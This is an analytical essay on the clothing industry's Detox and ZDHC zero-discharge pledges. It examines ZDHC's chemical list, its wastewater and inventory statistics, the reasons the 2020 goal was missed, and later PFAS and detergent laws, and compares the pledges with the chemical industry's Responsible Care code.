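Greenpeace used its July 2016 ranking of clothing companies to criticise ZDHC's chemical list. Greenpeace's *Detox Catwalk* (2016) assessed 19 signatories on their plans for 2020, their elimination of PFCs and their openness about suppliers and discharges. Only Inditex, H&M and Benetton were on track. Nike, Esprit, Li Ning and Limited Brands, the owner of Victoria's Secret, were in the bottom group. Sustainable Brands' *Greenpeace*, a trade-press article on the campaign, reported that Greenpeace had criticised 12 of the 19 for limiting their action to ZDHC's "flawed chemical list".

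Greenpeace (2016) complained partly about missing chemicals, naming PFCs and the solvent dimethylformamide (DMF). ZDHC's guidelines, published four months later, did include tests for six PFCs, but PFCs are a large family, and Greenpeace said in its entry on Nike that the ZDHC list lacked most of them. Greenpeace also objected to how ZDHC chose chemicals. It wanted brands to screen substances for hazardous properties and keep adding to their lists, and it thought ZDHC's method let known hazards through.

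Greenpeace also thought that a shared list let each brand avoid responsibility for its own pledge. It wanted companies to write their own MRSLs, set limits at the lowest levels that laboratories could detect and apply the rules to a supplier's whole factory, including the lines that made clothes for other customers. It told Ecotextile News, a trade magazine, that version 1.1 of the ZDHC list would not "translate into truly clean production on the ground".

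The brands had a practical reason to want one list. As ZDHC argued in its 2013 roadmap, a single brand often accounts for only a small percentage of a dye-house's business, so it has little power to change what the dye-house buys. Adidas (2011) had said from the start, in its own roadmap, that zero discharge "demands the collective action of industry, regulators and other stakeholders". If five customers send five lists with different limits, the dye-house has to pay for overlapping tests and the chemical supplier has no clear standard to design for.

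Later experience supported both sides. In 2018, most signatories told Greenpeace they were still detecting low levels of PFCs in wastewater, apparently because their suppliers used them for other customers. A brand can't easily solve that with a stricter list of its own, since the other customers haven't adopted it. But textile companies around Prato in Italy set tighter limits on the chemicals they bought, and found traces of APEs that could be contaminating their water. They might not have discovered that source under a looser common limit.

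Ambitious companies still went further than the common list. Of the 18 Detox signatories that belonged to ZDHC in 2018, six used its list and wastewater guidelines without additions, and eight had added some substances. The other four (H&M, Inditex, Benetton and Fast Retailing, the owner of Uniqlo) had their own lists. Thirteen signatories outside ZDHC also had their own lists, most of them stricter than ZDHC's. The greater danger was that the companies that did least would aim only for the common minimum.

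By then Greenpeace had softened its position. It wrote that "the objectives and implementation tools are converging", and that ZDHC had become a meaningful programme that could spread the Detox approach to the rest of the industry. It still wanted a significant update of the MRSL and lower reporting limits, and it proposed that ZDHC set a minimum for newcomers, with a mechanism to keep members moving beyond it. Greenpeace's position was now close to the brands' argument for a common list, on the condition that the list kept getting stricter.

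Greenpeace and ZDHC were never as far apart on the meaning of zero as their slogans suggested. In 2012 Greenpeace already described zero discharge as eliminating releases "down to the limits of what is technically feasible to detect", and by 2018 it called the lowest achievable level "technical zero". But Greenpeace wanted the best laboratories to determine the threshold, while ZDHC chose one that ordinary laboratories in many countries could meet.

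ZDHC later brought in outside experts. Apparel Views reported that a new Wastewater Council, with members from the textile industry, universities and the water treatment industry, oversaw version 2.0 of the guidelines, which came out in 2022. In October 2025 ZDHC added a limit of 1 microgram per litre for each of ten PFCs. Factories also have to test for DMF, but it has no pass-or-fail limit. These changes address the omissions Greenpeace had named nine years earlier, though not always strictly. For two of the ten PFCs, PFBS and PFHxA, the new limit is a hundred times higher than the 0.01 micrograms per litre in the 2016 guidelines.

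### A standard that a factory can fail

The 2011 pledges to eliminate all hazardous chemicals were of little practical use to a dye-house manager. With ZDHC's tools, the manager can look up a detergent before buying it, send the same laboratory report to several brands and learn from that report which chemical to trace. A brand can compare two suppliers on the same scale. Outsiders who see the results can identify which factory failed which test, which they couldn't do with the pledges.

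The ZDHC limits do not hold factories to the literal promise of no releases. A factory can now meet every limit while releasing listed chemicals below their reporting limits, metals up to a permitted level, and hazardous chemicals that are not on the list. The 2016 guidelines also excluded polymer production, leather processing, and treatment plants that the supplier did not control.

The test results also leave out the quantity released, although ZDHC's 2013 roadmap had defined the public's right to know in terms of "reported quantities of releases" for each facility and each year. A concentration of 4 micrograms per litre could mean 12 or 24 grams of nonylphenol a day, depending on how much water the factory discharged.

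## What had been achieved by 2020 and since

ZDHC conceded before the 2020 deadline that it had fallen short. In November 2019 its executive director, Frank Michel, presented the programme's first impact report in Amsterdam and said, "We haven't yet accomplished everything we set out to achieve back in 2011." Ecotextile News, which reported the remark, described the 2020 commitment as already missed.

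Michel also announced that in 98% of samples from members' supplier factories, laboratories had detected none of the 11 chemical groups that Greenpeace named in 2011. Greenpeace spoke at the launch too and called ZDHC's progress "fantastic". Ecotextile News was more cautious, noting that the result would depend on how much water the dye-houses used and that ZDHC's own brands and mills had not adopted its rules uniformly.

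ZDHC's *Our second Impact Report*, published in 2021, shows a larger shortfall than the 98% figure might suggest. Of the suppliers that tested their wastewater in April 2020, 55% met every limit for the chemicals on the MRSL. By October the share was 63%. Nine months after the deadline, more than a third of the factories that tested had not shown that they met the limits, let alone that they discharged none of the chemicals. About 30% of ZDHC's member brands did not yet require their suppliers to report wastewater results. The members' combined sales came to about a fifth of the global clothing and footwear market, so most of the industry was outside the programme.

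*A Decade of Transformation*, ZDHC's impact report for 2024, describes 2020 as the year ZDHC moved from "a finite 2020 goal to an infinite Roadmap to Zero programme". Because the new programme had no end date, it could not miss a deadline, though ZDHC has since set itself targets for 2030.

### What Greenpeace found in 2018 and 2021

Greenpeace judged the signatories more favourably than the wastewater results might suggest. In 2018 it announced that all 80 Detox companies had made significant progress. Among the committed brands, 72% reported that they had eliminated PFCs from their products, and Greenpeace said the other 28% were making good progress. An equal share were working towards publishing the names of their suppliers as far back as the dye-houses.

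Greenpeace's praise is some evidence of progress, because the group had spent seven years embarrassing these companies. But it relied on the companies' own answers and had a stake in showing that its campaign had worked. A brand can also remove PFCs from its products while its suppliers go on discharging them.

Greenpeace looked again in 2021, this time at 29 brands. In an interview about this "blind check" for ZDHC's *Our Third Impact Report*, Greenpeace campaigner Viola Wohlgemuth said the results on hazardous chemicals were mostly positive, both for eliminating them and for publishing wastewater data. She said leading companies were holding on to the 2020 goals and promoting them to the rest of the sector.

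Wohlgemuth was much less happy about the rest of the sector. Only around 15% of the industry had taken up programmes like ZDHC's, the same share Greenpeace gave for the signatories' production in 2018. The polluting practices the campaign had found in Asia and Central America were starting to appear in Africa, and growth in the amount of clothing was eroding the gains. Greenpeace called its report on the exercise *Self-Regulation: A Fashion Fairytale*, and Wohlgemuth argued for binding rules for every company.

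If Greenpeace was right on both points, the pledges changed how the signatories behaved and did little to recruit anyone else.

### What the 98% counted

ZDHC has described its best-known figure, 98%, in several ways. In 2019 Michel spoke of 98% of samples. In 2021 ZDHC described the same result as 98% of facilities, and announced that in 2020, again, 98% of suppliers that tested "had no detections" of restricted substances. That cannot be literally true if only 55% to 63% of suppliers met all the limits in 2020.

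The explanation is probably in a note beneath the chart. ZDHC had calculated an average for each chemical group, and the groups contained different numbers of chemicals and covered different sets of suppliers. This kind of average measures the share of test results that are clean, not the share of factories. For example, if 100 factories each test for 50 chemicals and laboratories detect a chemical in 100 of the 5,000 results, 98% of the results are clean. But if those 100 detections are spread over 45 factories, only 55 factories are clean.

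Incomplete tests may also account for part of the gap, because a factory that doesn't test for one of the chemicals cannot show that it met every limit. ZDHC warned readers not to draw conclusions about an overall average from the chart, but it drew one itself in its headline about 98% of suppliers.

ZDHC also changed which factories it included in the figure. For 2019 it used suppliers that had tested consecutively between 2017 and 2019, which were presumably among the most committed. For 2020 it used every supplier that tested in April. For 2021 it returned to a narrower group, suppliers that had been reporting since April 2020, because it said newcomers were still phasing out the listed chemicals. ZDHC again reported 98%, but also reported that 72% of suppliers met every MRSL limit in October 2021 and 22% exceeded at least one.

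Some of the 2021 figures are plainly wrong. ZDHC reported that 94% of suppliers in India met the MRSL limits and 18% exceeded at least one of them, but these groups can't overlap and the percentages total 112%. The results for Turkey and China are identical on four measures, probably because someone copied one country's figures into the other's entry. These errors don't invalidate the whole data set, but they suggest that nobody outside ZDHC had checked the summary closely.

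### From 19% to 79%

ZDHC's other main measure is the percentage of a factory's dyes, detergents and other chemical products that conform to the MRSL. Suppliers list the products they use in an online inventory called InCheck, and ZDHC calculates the percentage from those lists. The average rose from 19.27% in 2020, according to ZDHC's *A Natural Capital Approach*, to 79% by 2025.

The table shows this series, from ZDHC's impact report for 2025, alongside the wastewater results for each October from its earlier reports. The 2025 report has no matching wastewater figure because its charts cover only ordinary pollution, such as suspended solids.

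| Year | Recorded products that conform to the MRSL | Suppliers that met every MRSL wastewater limit | Suppliers that exceeded at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 19% | 63% | – |
| 2021 | 45% | 72% | 22% |
| 2022 | 67% | 72.5% | 19.6% |
| 2023 | 72% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| 2024 | 75% | 72.4% | 23.5% |
| 2025 | 79% | – | – |

Between 2021 and 2024 the share of conforming products rose by 30 percentage points, while the share of factories with fully compliant wastewater barely changed. If dye-houses had been replacing large quantities of banned chemicals with safer ones, their wastewater should have become cleaner.

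One possible reason is that a product gains MRSL conformance only when somebody has shown that it meets the list. A harmless detergent whose maker has never submitted it may therefore count as non-conformant, along with products that contain banned chemicals. ZDHC's database listed 42,939 products at the end of 2020 and 166,915 in 2025. When a maker certifies a detergent that a mill has used for years, the mill's score improves without any change in its wastewater. The certificate still gives the mill evidence about a product it previously had to take on trust. ZDHC's figures do not separate newly certified products from newly adopted ones.

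ZDHC instead attributes the flat wastewater results to new factories, which keep joining and start from a lower level. This is plausible, since the number of suppliers registered with ZDHC rose by 49% between 2022 and 2024, and the 2021 figure came from a group with some experience of testing. ZDHC also revised its chemical list during the period. To separate these effects, ZDHC would have to follow the same factories from year to year and publish the results.

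The share of suppliers exceeding limits rose from 19% in April 2022 to a peak of 26%, which ZDHC called a sign of "growing engagement and transparency". In its report for 2025, ZDHC described a fall in exceeded limits for ordinary pollutants as encouraging. If a rise and a fall both count as progress, the measure can't show when the programme is failing.

### Who files an inventory

The 79% figure covers only a small part of ZDHC's own network. In 2024 only 1,599 of 12,972 registered suppliers, or 12%, filed full chemical inventories, a level ZDHC itself called insufficient. In 2025 about 2,000 of 14,938 did, or 13.4%. Factories that keep full inventories probably manage their chemicals better than those that don't, so the average for all registered suppliers is likely to be below 79%. Nobody has a comparable figure for mills that have never dealt with ZDHC.

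ZDHC calculates the score from the number of products, regardless of their weight. A mill that used 90 conforming products and ten non-conforming ones would score 90%, even if those ten made up most of the chemicals it used by weight. ZDHC also counts every monthly report equally, so a supplier that files 12 reports a year affects the average 12 times as much as a supplier that files one.

The series is steadier than these problems might suggest. For 2024, ZDHC calculated 76.3% using only suppliers that deal directly with clothing brands, and its later calculation across the whole network gave 75%. The figures for 2021 are harder to reconcile. ZDHC reported at the time that conformance rose from about 65% in January to 81% in December, but its later series puts the average for that year at 45%.

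The share of suppliers that met all the limits for ordinary pollution rose from 32% in October 2022 to 85% six months later. ZDHC attributes the improvement to a new version of its guidelines, which required factories to test for these pollutants only after treatment. Testing treated water is a reasonable way to judge a treatment plant, but because the testing rules changed, the increase is not evidence that rivers received less pollution.

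### Two readings of zero

The 98% and the 19% can both be true because the first is a share of wastewater test results and the second is a share of chemical products. A dye-house in 2020 might have stored 100 products and had proof of conformance for only 19. Many of the other 81 might have contained no listed chemical. Where one did, the factory's water might have diluted the chemical below the reporting limit, or the laboratory might have found it in one result out of 50. The two averages also came from different groups of factories.

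Each figure bears on a different part of a pledge such as H&M's, which covered both the use and discharge of hazardous chemicals. The 98% is evidence about discharge. If zero means that a laboratory reports nothing above its limit, factories in the programme were close to zero for most of the listed chemicals, most of the time. This was an achievement in an industry where, by ZDHC's account, almost nobody ten years earlier could see what chemicals suppliers were using.

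In 2020, the year by which the brands had promised to reach zero discharge, the factories that kept inventories had recognised proof for only 19% of the products they used. This does not show that the other products were hazardous, but it gives little support to a claim of success.

Neither figure shows that the brands kept their original promise, which was to eliminate all hazardous chemicals across all their suppliers. Both figures cover only the chemicals on ZDHC's list and only the factories that reported.

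ZDHC reads zero in a third way, as no intentional use. In 2021 it said "with confidence" that its community was no longer intentionally using the listed chemical groups, and attributed what remained to contamination. A year later it said the same of "a majority" of the community. Wastewater tests can detect a chemical but cannot show whether it was used intentionally.

Joseph Romano, a retired chemicals manager who worked on ZDHC from the beginning, recalls someone at a senior meeting suggesting that the brands' chief executives be filmed drinking a glass of water from a factory's discharge pipe. "That was zero discharge, and then it got real," he told ZDHC.

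### Are the rivers cleaner?

ZDHC has collected far more wastewater data than Greenpeace ever had. By the end of 2020 its database held nearly 7,500 test reports from 87 approved laboratories. The laboratories are independent of the factories, but ZDHC summarizes the results itself, and outsiders have struggled to check its summaries. Manfred Santen of Greenpeace complained to ZDHC in 2021 of a "frustrating lack of access to the wastewater data", and Wohlgemuth made the same complaint a year later.

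Santen preferred the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs' website, though it too covers only the factories that publish their results. Santen also warned that progress figures often leave out heavy metals, which kept turning up in wastewater. ZDHC reported that 97% of suppliers with a result for metals met its requirements in April 2020, but those requirements allow some metals.

To measure what the programme changed, researchers would need results from before it began. ZDHC worked with Quantis, a sustainability consultancy, to estimate the benefits of its rules. Quantis calculated that wastewater would be 86% less toxic to freshwater life at ZDHC's aspirational level than at its foundational level, mostly because it would contain less lead, cadmium and chromium. This estimate is a modelled comparison of two levels of ZDHC's own standard, so it does not show how rivers changed between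 2011 and 2025.

Nicolas Loz De Coëtgourhant of Quantis told ZDHC that future studies should collect data before any change takes place, because most of the data Quantis had already reflected the foundational level. Loz De Coëtgourhant still thought the evidence was good enough to recommend the MRSL to any company unsure how to act on chemical pollution. ZDHC now warns against treating such modelled results as industry averages.

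ZDHC cites independent research from 2025 that found four rivers around Dhaka, Bangladesh, highly polluted, with alarmingly low oxygen. Yet in October 2021, 97% of 315 suppliers in Bangladesh met the MRSL limits, the best result among the countries ZDHC listed for that month.

A very high pass rate at participating factories is evidently compatible with a badly polluted river. An estimated 500 to 700 factories discharge dyes and heavy metals into the waterways around Dhaka and two neighbouring districts, and the rivers also receive household sewage. Low oxygen is usually a sign of sewage and other organic waste, which the MRSL does not address. The rivers might be worse without ZDHC.

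The clothing retailer Primark has begun to study the connection with Oxford Molecular Biosensors, which uses living organisms to measure the toxicity of water samples. The project selected ten factories with a large potential effect on the rivers and combined their data with a computer model of the river system. The model estimates where pollution from factories, homes and other industries travels and builds up. Within two hours, the biosensors show how the whole mixture affects a living organism, which can't be determined from a list of separate chemical concentrations.

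Peter Walters, Primark's manager for chemicals and environmental sustainability, told ZDHC that concentration limits are only part of the picture. So far the project has mapped where the pressure on the rivers is greatest, but it has not shown whether that pressure has fallen since the brands made their pledges. Its scientists say they lack enough ecological data. None of ZDHC's impact reports for 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2025 includes before-and-after measurements of any river. The strongest evidence of improvement is therefore still the test results of factories that took part by choice or because their customers required it.

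### The target for 2030

ZDHC now wants 100% of the chemical formulations used in its community, and 70% of those used across the global industry, to conform to the MRSL by 2030. It also says it is working towards zero discharge by the same year, a decade after the original deadline, but it has a method for measuring progress only on the two percentage targets.

The new target is easier to check than the old one, but it is a weaker commitment. It covers the status of the products that factories buy rather than what the factories discharge.

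The community target may be within reach for the suppliers that report. Their average rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. At that pace it would reach 99% in 2030, if the remaining products are no harder to replace or certify than the earlier ones. The larger difficulty is that thousands of registered suppliers do not file full inventories, so ZDHC cannot count their products.

The industry target is even harder to assess. The current figure of 79% is already above 70%, but it comes from about 2,000 factories that volunteered their data, and most of the world's mills have never filed an inventory. ZDHC acknowledges that a "credible 2030 number requires credible 2030 data", and lists wider reporting among its priorities. In the same report, it agrees with other industry bodies that "incremental, voluntary, awareness-led progress" is no longer enough on its own to meet 2030 environmental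 commitments.

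## Why the 2020 goal was missed

The consultancy Universalia interviewed 38 people in and around ZDHC in September and October 2020 for its *Mid-Term Review of the Core Support and Implementation Grant to Stichting ZDHC* (2020). Seven of them were current or former ZDHC board members. The review is independent of ZDHC, but its purpose was to judge a grant, not to explain the missed deadline. The Laudes Foundation had given ZDHC €1.75 million over four years and wanted to know whether the grant was effective. Laudes began as the C&A Foundation, and C&A was one of ZDHC's founders.

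The consultants called their findings "a mostly good news story", so they were not hostile critics. But the causes of the miss have to be inferred from complaints by members, suppliers and outsiders, and some of those complaints came from one unnamed person.

### Clean chemistry at the lowest price

Brands asked their suppliers to use safer chemicals but then, by several accounts, gave the order to whoever was cheapest. One interviewee said that most brands placed their orders first and checked how a factory managed its chemicals afterwards, which in effect approved everything in that factory's supply chain. Checking first takes time and money, and it may turn up problems that the brand would feel obliged to deal with.

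Some brands hire buying agents to place their orders, and an agent who knows nothing about a brand's chemical commitments can choose a mill that doesn't meet them.

Suppliers noticed that cleaner production brought them little extra business. A chemical industry representative told Universalia there was no proof that chemical companies had gained sales through ZDHC. Another interviewee, from the brands' side, said joining ZDHC's database cost a supplier $1,400 and provided only about half the information the supplier needed on its chemicals.

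ZDHC had also unintentionally encouraged chemical companies to buy cheap certificates. It accepted several certifiers with different methods and prices, and gave products assessed at the same level the same status, whichever certifier had assessed them. Companies therefore had little reason to pay for a more thorough assessment.

Universalia could not say how common price-led buying was among ZDHC's brands, calling it "not well understood". Research from outside the programme gives the suppliers' view some support. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Dara O'Rourke, spent four years studying the Higg Facility Environmental Module, which factories use to measure their environmental performance. According to Ecotextile News' *Report fashion sustainability tools have limited impact*, they found that slow progress on transparency and "a lack of incentives between buyers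 and factories" had limited its effect. Laudes paid for that study too, but it examined a different tool and reached much the same conclusion as ZDHC's suppliers, that factories would change substantially only if their environmental performance won or lost them orders.

### Whether it paid to take part

In 2018 the accountancy firm PwC examined whether removing hazardous chemicals made commercial sense. ZDHC's *Executive Summary of report released* (2018) reported that most of the manufacturers, chemical companies, brands and retailers surveyed agreed that there was a commercial case for doing so, and that the benefits of an MRSL outweighed the costs.

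Universalia described the same study much less favourably, writing that PwC "was unable to show a business case". Respondents widely agreed that the programme was the right thing to do but could not show that the industry could support its costs.

The two accounts are compatible, because a manager can believe that a common chemical list saves money without having figures to prove it. The questions also differed in scope. A mill can benefit from having one list instead of five and still find the whole programme, with its fees, inventories and laboratory tests, too expensive. Two years later, Universalia found the same uncertainty among chemical suppliers, manufacturers and brands, who all said it was too early to tell whether the benefits exceeded the costs. A member of ZDHC's governance called the programme the most expensive sustainability project in the supply chain.

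PwC repeated the exercise in 2022, and this time ZDHC reported that the benefits "far outweigh the costs for most stakeholders". But only members can read the full study, so outsiders can't check how PwC reached that conclusion. Some members said they had cut their use of chemicals by up to 30% after analysing their inventories. The largest benefits went to companies that had built the programme deeply into their business, and those may have been the companies it suited best anyway.

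Even if the 2022 result is right, it came too late to help with the 2020 goal. A dye-house owner deciding in 2016 whether to buy better detergents had a customer's request but no good evidence that the expense would pay off.

### Nobody could check a member's progress

In late 2020, ZDHC still had no way to track a member's progress against its commitments. Members could not see which companies were ordering products that met the MRSL, or in what proportion. ZDHC's public map showed 1,221 suppliers and how well their wastewater met the guidelines. The map could also link each factory to the brands it supplied, but in late October 2020 it contained only three such links.

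Brands had started to assess themselves each year, with the accountancy firm KPMG verifying the results. They were partway through the second round at the time of Universalia's review, and ZDHC had not yet decided what to publish. The options included a public leader board and a presentation without the brands' names. ZDHC worried that a scheme that was too threatening would discourage companies from joining.

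In the meantime, a brand could get credit just for belonging to ZDHC. One outsider told the consultants that "if you are a contributor it is considered good per se", although some brands did not know where their products were dyed or printed. That is one person's opinion, but others described the same gap. One interviewee asked whether ZDHC could expel a company at all. A staff member gave only a partial answer, saying that after three years without improvement, ZDHC would question whether a brand should keep its seat.

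Greenpeace's product tests and rankings had once created consequences for brands that fell short. By 2020 Greenpeace was much less active, and some interviewees, including people on brands' own sustainability teams, thought this had made the work harder. Without a public campaign to point to, a sustainability manager has more difficulty getting a budget from colleagues who are thinking about next season's costs.

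In 2022, ZDHC launched the Detox Fashion Radar, a public benchmark of brands' engagement and their progress in carrying out the programme.

### Slow decisions and late tools

ZDHC let any member join its working groups and had 23 groups and task teams by 2020. Wide participation gave companies a stake in the rules but slowed the work. One interviewee was on a team of 17 in which only four people took part. Another wanted ZDHC to "ditch the slowest 20% and move faster". A third complained that ambitious brands had to aim lower to work with the rest.

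The longest delay may have come from the chemical companies. They knew what was in the dyes and detergents, and ZDHC's database was of little use without that information. Many of them withheld it for a time, and a member of ZDHC's governance compared the database in that period to a Rolls-Royce with no fuel. An interviewee who had followed the dispute said the companies were "paralysing the ZDHC vehicle" while they demanded concessions. The two sides settled in 2019, when ZDHC gave the chemical industry a larger part in running the programme.

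This dispute also shows why ZDHC could not have gone ahead with just a few keen brands. A small group could have agreed on rules sooner, but it would still have needed the recipes. Universalia thought ZDHC's broad membership had increased its influence but made it somewhat slower and less ambitious, which seems fair.

Partly as a result, the tools came late, and the brands spent most of the nearly nine years they had allowed themselves building what they needed to start. According to Universalia, ZDHC issued its first MRSL in 2014, opened the chemical part of its database in 2016, launched the platform for disclosing discharges in 2017 and added the inventory tool in 2018. Its programme for manufacturers started in mid-2020, after the deadline in the standard Detox commitment had passed.

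ZDHC admitted in November 2019 that it would fall short, so the pandemic can't explain the miss. The pandemic did make matters worse in 2020 by squeezing sustainability budgets and disrupting testing, and some factories' results showed more contamination than expected.

### Chemicals without a ready substitute

Some chemicals were hard to replace even for a company that wanted to. One was DMF, a solvent used to make synthetic leather, which workers can absorb through the skin. Greenpeace had criticised its absence from the chemical list in 2016. ZDHC kept it on the candidate list instead of banning it.

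Engineers on a pilot project in China changed a factory's production process so that it no longer needed the solvent DMF, but they did not find a chemical to replace it. According to Universalia, output from the new process had risen by 2020 and other factories were converting to it. ZDHC kept calling for a chemical substitute because factories that had not converted still used DMF.

Carbon disulphide, which manufacturers use to turn wood pulp into viscose (also called rayon), was harder to replace. ZDHC found no ready substitute, so in April 2020 it published guidelines for controlling wastewater and air emissions from viscose plants. They were among the first of their kind for the industry worldwide, but Universalia noted that they stayed close to European Union guidelines that were already ten years old.

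Nobody could have kept the literal promise of 2011, because it covered every hazardous chemical and some had no workable substitute. The lack of substitutes explains much less about the results ZDHC reported in 2020. The MRSL leaves out chemicals without a workable substitute, so DMF and carbon disulphide did not count against a factory. Even so, more than a third of the factories that tested that October did not meet all the limits. They must have failed for other reasons, such as contaminated supplies, incomplete testing, old habits or the price of alternatives.

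### What a penalty would have changed

Price-led buying was mostly a failure of will. The brands could have chosen cleaner mills, but many apparently preferred cheaper ones. A large enough penalty could have changed that choice, if somebody could detect the breach.

Suppose a brand orders 10 million shirts a year, and a clean mill charges two cents more per shirt than a polluting one. The brand saves $200,000 a year by using the polluting mill. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $2 million to make the clean mill cheaper. If nobody can trace the shirts to the dye-house, the chance of being caught is close to zero and no realistic fine would be large enough. ZDHC was in roughly that position, with only three brand links on its map, so it would have needed the tracking system before penalties could work.

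A penalty would also have dealt with members that joined and did little. Expulsion might have been enough, since these companies valued membership for the reputation it gave them. ZDHC could have adopted an expulsion rule without government help, but it chose to recruit members instead.

It is less clear that penalties would have sped up the working groups. Members with money at stake attend more meetings but also push harder for loose rules. The chemical companies had made no Detox commitment, so they would have faced no penalty for withholding their recipes unless a law covered them too.

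Penalising viscose producers over carbon disulphide in 2020 would have punished them for failing to do something nobody knew how to do. A penalty announced in 2011 might have had some effect by making a substitute more valuable to invent. The brands could also have stopped buying viscose, but none of the early pledges suggests they considered this. Similarly, fining a dye-house for accidental contamination from a chemical that its supplier never disclosed does little good unless the dye-house can recover the fine from the supplier.

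So a penalty backed by good tracking would probably have removed two of the causes, cheap orders and inactive members, but left much of the technical problem. It might also have discouraged some companies from signing.

### The companies that never signed

A pledge can penalise only the companies that sign it. By 2024 ZDHC had 57 signatory brands, in an industry with many thousands. A few companies outside the programme used its chemical list, and a dye-house that changes detergents for one customer often changes them for all. But a brand that competes only on price can gain from staying out, because it avoids the cleaner-production costs its rivals pay.

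Viola Wohlgemuth of Greenpeace made this argument in ZDHC's report for 2021. She said some companies were investing in change, while others were "making a lot of money by polluting the whole country". She wanted a supply-chain law that people could enforce in court and an international textile tax to pay for cleaning up polluted places. She thought Germany's existing supply-chain law was far too weak.

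European and American lawmakers have so far relied more on limits on chemicals in finished clothes. They can ban the sale in their own markets of any shirt that exceeds the limits, wherever it was dyed, so the limits apply to both signatories and non-signatories.

| Law | What it covers | Applies from | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2016/26 | Nonylphenol ethoxylates in washable textiles | 3 February 2021 | Below 0.01% by weight |
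| California Assembly Bill 1817 | PFAS in new clothing and other textiles | 1 January 2025 | No intentional use; below 100 parts per million of total organic fluorine, and below 50 from 2027 |
| New York's PFAS law for clothing | PFAS in new clothing | 1 January 2025 | No intentional use |
| French law of 27 February 2025 | PFAS in clothing, shoes and waterproofing products for them | 1 January 2026 | Only traces below a level set by decree |
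| EU Regulation 2024/2462 | PFHxA and related chemicals in clothing and shoes for the public | 10 October 2026 | 25 parts per billion for PFHxA and its salts; 1,000 for related chemicals |

PFAS is the current name for the large chemical family that Greenpeace's campaign called PFCs. When manufacturers gave up older stain repellents, many switched to chemicals that break down into PFHxA, a member of this family. The laws exempt some products that are hard to make without PFAS or give them more time. France exempts certain protective clothing, and California and New York gave outdoor clothing for severe wet conditions until 2028.

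The EU's 2005 ban on nonylphenol ethoxylates, which belong to the detergent group APEs, restricted their use in the EU's own textile factories, but shops could still import cloth washed with them elsewhere. The 2016 regulation closed this gap by limiting the amount left in textiles, including imports. A 200-gram T-shirt must now contain less than 20 milligrams of nonylphenol ethoxylates.

A product limit controls some chemicals much better than others. PFAS stain repellents have to stay on a jacket to work, so a mill has to stop applying them to jackets it sells to France. But a mill can still wash its cloth with nonylphenol ethoxylates, rinse it thoroughly and sell a T-shirt that meets the European limit. The Detox pledges covered what goes into the river, which the European import limit controls only indirectly.

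### Tests of ultra-fast fashion

Companies can also break these laws, and recent tests suggest that some of the newest and cheapest sellers do. Shein, an online retailer that adds thousands of new styles at very low prices, never signed a Detox commitment. Greenpeace Germany tested 47 Shein products in 2022 and found hazardous chemicals above EU limits in seven. In 2025 it tested 56 Shein garments, and 18 exceeded the limits.

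Greenpeace chose the items, so the result of 18 out of 56 can't be generalized to everything Shein sells, and the difference between the two years may only reflect what the campaigners bought. The tests do show that clothes over the legal limits were reaching European customers several years after some of the limits took effect. The limits are hard to enforce partly because Shein's customers often receive single parcels from abroad, whereas a customs officer can stop and sample a container bound for a chain of shops. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024.

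A law therefore depends on detection, as the penalty on the invented brand does. But a law lets a regulator test any seller's goods and order them off the market, even if the seller never agreed to take part.

### Did the pledges lead to the laws?

The timing alone would allow three different stories. The pledges may have prepared the way for the laws, delayed them or simply come first.

There is little sign that the pledges delayed the EU limit on the detergents. Sweden proposed the limit in 2013, two years after the first pledges. The European Commission adopted it in January 2016 and gave companies five years to adjust, so lawmakers evidently did not wait to see whether the brands would meet their 2020 goal. They might have moved faster without the pledges, but showing that would require evidence from the record of the negotiations.

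The idea did not start with Greenpeace, because the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation had found these detergents in towels and T-shirts before Greenpeace's Detox campaign began. The campaign's tests in 2011 and 2012 extended the evidence to big brands and many more countries, which may have helped the Swedish proposal.

The case that voluntary pledges prepared the way for laws is stronger for PFAS. Most of the Detox brands said they had removed these chemicals from their products by 2018, so lawmakers who later banned them could point to large companies already selling clothes without them. ZDHC's *Impact Report* for 2022 gives a 97% fall in detections of PFCs in wastewater, which ZDHC attributes to lower use, but doesn't give the starting figure. However, demand for the bans came from a much wider worry about PFAS in water and in people's blood. The French law also covers cosmetics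 and ski wax, which the clothing pledges can't explain.

ZDHC did little to prepare its members for regulation. Lobbying was outside its remit, and it had very little contact with policymakers. In 2020 its database did not show whether a product met standards such as the EU's Ecolabel, so buyers had to look that up separately. Several of the people Universalia interviewed wanted stronger laws, and some were struggling to keep up with existing ones.

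Overall the pledges probably made some of the laws easier to pass and to obey, without being the main reason for them.

### Does the miss prove the pledges useless?

The missed goal shows that the brands promised more than they delivered. Calling the pledges useless would require showing that the factories would have been just as clean without them. Because there are no measurements from before 2011, nobody can show this or prove how much good the pledges did.

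The best available comparison starts only in 2019. ZDHC followed about 160 factories that published wastewater results in both rounds of every year from 2019 to 2022. Their average conformance with the MRSL limits rose from 77% to about 85%. The group had no new entrants, so the rise gives some support to ZDHC's claim that newcomers were holding down its yearly averages. But these factories all volunteered and kept publishing, and there is no matching group outside the programme. Factories that were doing badly may also have stopped publishing, which would have removed them from the group.

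An improvement of eight percentage points in three years is modest, and the programme may not have caused all of it. The synthetic-leather factories are a clearer example of its effect, because ZDHC helped to organise the project in which they changed a process that had depended on DMF. But Universalia concluded in 2020 that ZDHC had yet to change chemical management on a large scale. It had mostly built tools, though its wastewater tests can still catch chemicals that a legal limit on the finished garment misses.

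## Two older chemical programmes with measured results

The clothing pledges have no proper comparison group, and ZDHC could not track its members' progress. Two American programmes from around 1990 left much better evidence. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected figures on toxic chemicals from factories above a certain size and published them, plant by plant, in the Toxics Release Inventory. The factories estimate their own releases, so the figures are imperfect. But members and non-members of voluntary programmes both have to report, so economists could compare them.

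### The chemical industry's own code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when another was careless. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code named Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

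The code contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company choose its targets. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies graded themselves once a year. The association said it would expel persistent offenders but had never done so, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

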